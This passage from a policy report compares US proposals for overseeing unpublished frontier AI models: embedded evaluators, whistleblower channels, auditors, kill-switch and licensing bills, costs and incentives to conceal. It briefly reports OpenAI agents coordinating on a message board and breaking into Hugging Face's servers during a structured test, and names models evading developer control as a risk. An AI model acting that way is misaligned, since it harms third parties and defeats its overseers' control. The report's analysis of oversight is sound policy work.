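An inspector who works inside the company could notice changes between reports. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants already have federal inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. Since mid-October, Anthropic has given six METR researchers access to new Claude models and employee-like privileges, according to Punto Informatico. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators. They would judge for themselves whether a company's safety practices were good enough, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

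Embedded evaluators could see how staff use a model, what it has permission to do, and which warnings the company dismisses. At OpenAI, they might have heard about the agents' message board when an internal team did, a month before the monitoring alert. They might still not have stopped the test. OpenAI's own staff let it continue after the alert, and an evaluator with access but no authority could only have objected. Six people also can't follow everything in a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, but the government evaluators in the SAFE draft would not need one.

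Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its inspectors. SB 53 makes large developers provide an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates on how the company is handling a complaint. But the channel is required only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across an unreported model might not qualify.

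A narrow definition of who is protected loses most of the benefit. In the earlier example of a secret project with 30 staff, legal protection for everyone raised the chance of at least one report in a year from 26% to 60%. If the law protected only five of the 30, the chance would be about 33%.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Lawmakers could easily add one, and it would cost far less than hiring inspectors. But whistleblowers can report only what they notice and recognise as wrong, so they would not report a dangerous model that everyone in the company believes is safe.

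Auditors are the option closest to taking effect. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

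An auditor could find out whether a company follows its own procedures, for example by comparing its log of internal models with its computing records, which would help with the information gap. But the auditor could show that the procedures were adequate only if someone outside the company had set a standard for them. A deadline for hiring auditors also doesn't determine what they may see or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings.

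### Duties on the company

Kwon and Casper's first two gaps arise because the law has to decide what counts as a deployment or a new model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the company instead. The law would cover a developer because of its size, perhaps measured by its spending on AI research, and the developer's duties would extend to everything it did with frontier models. It would have to maintain good security and report honestly even when it had released nothing, and nobody would have to decide whether the latest round of training had produced a new model.

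This approach suits dangers that come from how a company works, such as weak security or badly isolated tests. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular model should go on sale, so a government might also want a rule for that.

The choice of threshold could undermine a rule that applies before publication. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the thresholds in a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The budget test is essential because a company that kept all its models to itself would have no revenue from them. A law that relied on revenue alone would therefore exempt the developers that critics expect to work in secret.

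### Four federal proposals compared

Besides the MONITOR Act, which would license releases, four federal proposals from the second half of 2026 could apply to unpublished models. They differ most in who would have the power to stop such a model.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Does it cover unpublished models? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Internal or external deployment; growth in capabilities | Yes | Commerce secretary |
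| FRONTIER Act, revised | Training frontier models | Apparently | Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing cost and revenue, then a dangerous incident | Probably not if nobody outside has access | Homeland security secretary |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Size of developer; an imminent risk of mass harm for any order to stop | Yes | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

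SAFE is the most demanding. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, with emergency powers for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could matter as much as the testing, because a victim like Hugging Face could claim compensation without showing that the model was on sale.

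FRONTIER would leave more to private organisations. Under the July version, a company that trained frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These duties would begin with training, whether or not the company released the model. The government would license the reviewers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Hashim and colleagues consider the revised version the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

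The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have applied to that incident. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI had not offered its prototype to anyone, and the attack grew out of a structured test.

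One possible reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on general release. A lawyer could also argue that the agents left the structured test when they entered another company's servers. But a court would have to rule on these arguments, and a government trying to stop hundreds of agents would not want to wait.

The bill's financial thresholds are also uncertain, because press accounts of them conflict. In Broadband Breakfast's account, the bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If that revenue must come from a particular model, hardly any new model would be covered while it was still at the frontier. Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle* gives the two figures as alternatives and applies the revenue test to the company's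 whole AI business, a test OpenAI would easily meet.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard for the government to stop a model at any stage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could do so only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask a judge for an order, and the bill would bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

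Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Outside evaluators could also certify themselves. Ramakrishnan, the co-author of the Carnegie paper, called the bill "astonishingly bad". *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces kinder comments from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. He finds the bill weaker than FRONTIER on rule-making and emergency shutdowns but better on auditors, whom companies would employ continuously and give more access. He also sees why someone who distrusted the executive branch might want weaker shutdown powers. Anthropic had obvious grounds for distrust because the government had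 suspended its models in June, though it also had an obvious interest in the outcome.

The company has since asked for more than its draft contained, at least in Amodei's November outline. It has also said it will revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

Congress may not pass any of these bills soon. From January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need some Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end a Senate filibuster, and many more to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override a presidential veto.

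### Cost and the supply of inspectors

Requiring approval before training or internal use would cost developers more than requiring it before publication, because it would also cover models that never earn revenue and any delay would hold up the research itself. Large companies can bear the expense more easily than small ones. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people in the leading laboratories sincerely worry about safety, but points out that cheap open-weight rivals also threaten their business. High size thresholds would spare small developers but would miss a small one that built something dangerous.

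Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, worries instead that companies may aim for whatever minimum the government sets and stop competing to be safer. He tells Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that this would create a "false baseline of safety". This could well happen with a checklist, but it is less likely with embedded evaluators, who can object to practices that no rule anticipated. He also assumes that companies compete on safety now, and the incidents of 2026 give limited support for that assumption.

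Finding inspectors would be difficult. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the government's decision to suspend Anthropic's models in June. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that with so few developers to assess, using government testers could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry.

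Government testers are independent of the companies, though not necessarily of the president. In November, staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A president who controlled the inspectors could withhold permission to train a model or use it internally from a company he disliked, and the public would find this harder to notice than a blocked release.

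Inspections could also face a legal challenge. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, and Bullock thinks even the access provisions in Anthropic's draft have problems under it. Courts allow inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries, including mining and firearms dealing. Congress could make consent to inspection a condition of a licence, or let inspectors apply for warrants.

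### New reasons to hide

A rule on training or internal use would also give companies a motive for concealment that a publication rule does not. The strength of that motive depends on what the regulator can do with the information. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose model is worth $7.5 billion through internal use, never plans to sell it and would lose a month's sales, about $5.4 billion, if punished for hiding it. If reporting the model costs $10 million and carries no risk of an order to stop using it, the developer would gain from hiding it only if the chance of punishment were below 0.2%. If reporting also carries a 25% chance that the regulator stops all use of the model, that threshold rises to about 35%.

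A government can therefore manage with few inspectors if it wants only information, but it needs to be much better at catching developers who break the rules if it wants the power to refuse. That is a reason to put evaluators in the companies and protect whistleblowers before requiring permission for internal use. The SAFE draft partly reverses this order. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, and most other measures would follow after 18 months. In the meantime, developers would know that a report could lead to a shutdown, and the government would have few ways to find out what they had left out.

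### Rivals outside the law

None of these rules would bind a developer that trained and used its models abroad. The United States can require approval of a foreign model before companies sell it to Americans, but it can't inspect a laboratory in Beijing without China's consent. It could attach safety conditions to export licences for American chips, though Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy under those licences.

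How much time American developers would lose depends on how much AI speeds up their research. During a waiting period, a company can keep using its previous model. If the wait lasts *W* days and the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one did, the company falls behind by *W* × (1 − 1/*r*) days. If *r* is 1.1, a wait of 60 to 90 days sets the company back five to eight days. If *r* is 2, the same wait sets it back 30 to 45 days for each new model, which is a quarter to three-eighths of the four-month lead that the best closed models have over the best open-weight ones. The rule would therefore delay companies most when AI contributes a lot to research, which is also when the rule's supporters most want it to apply.
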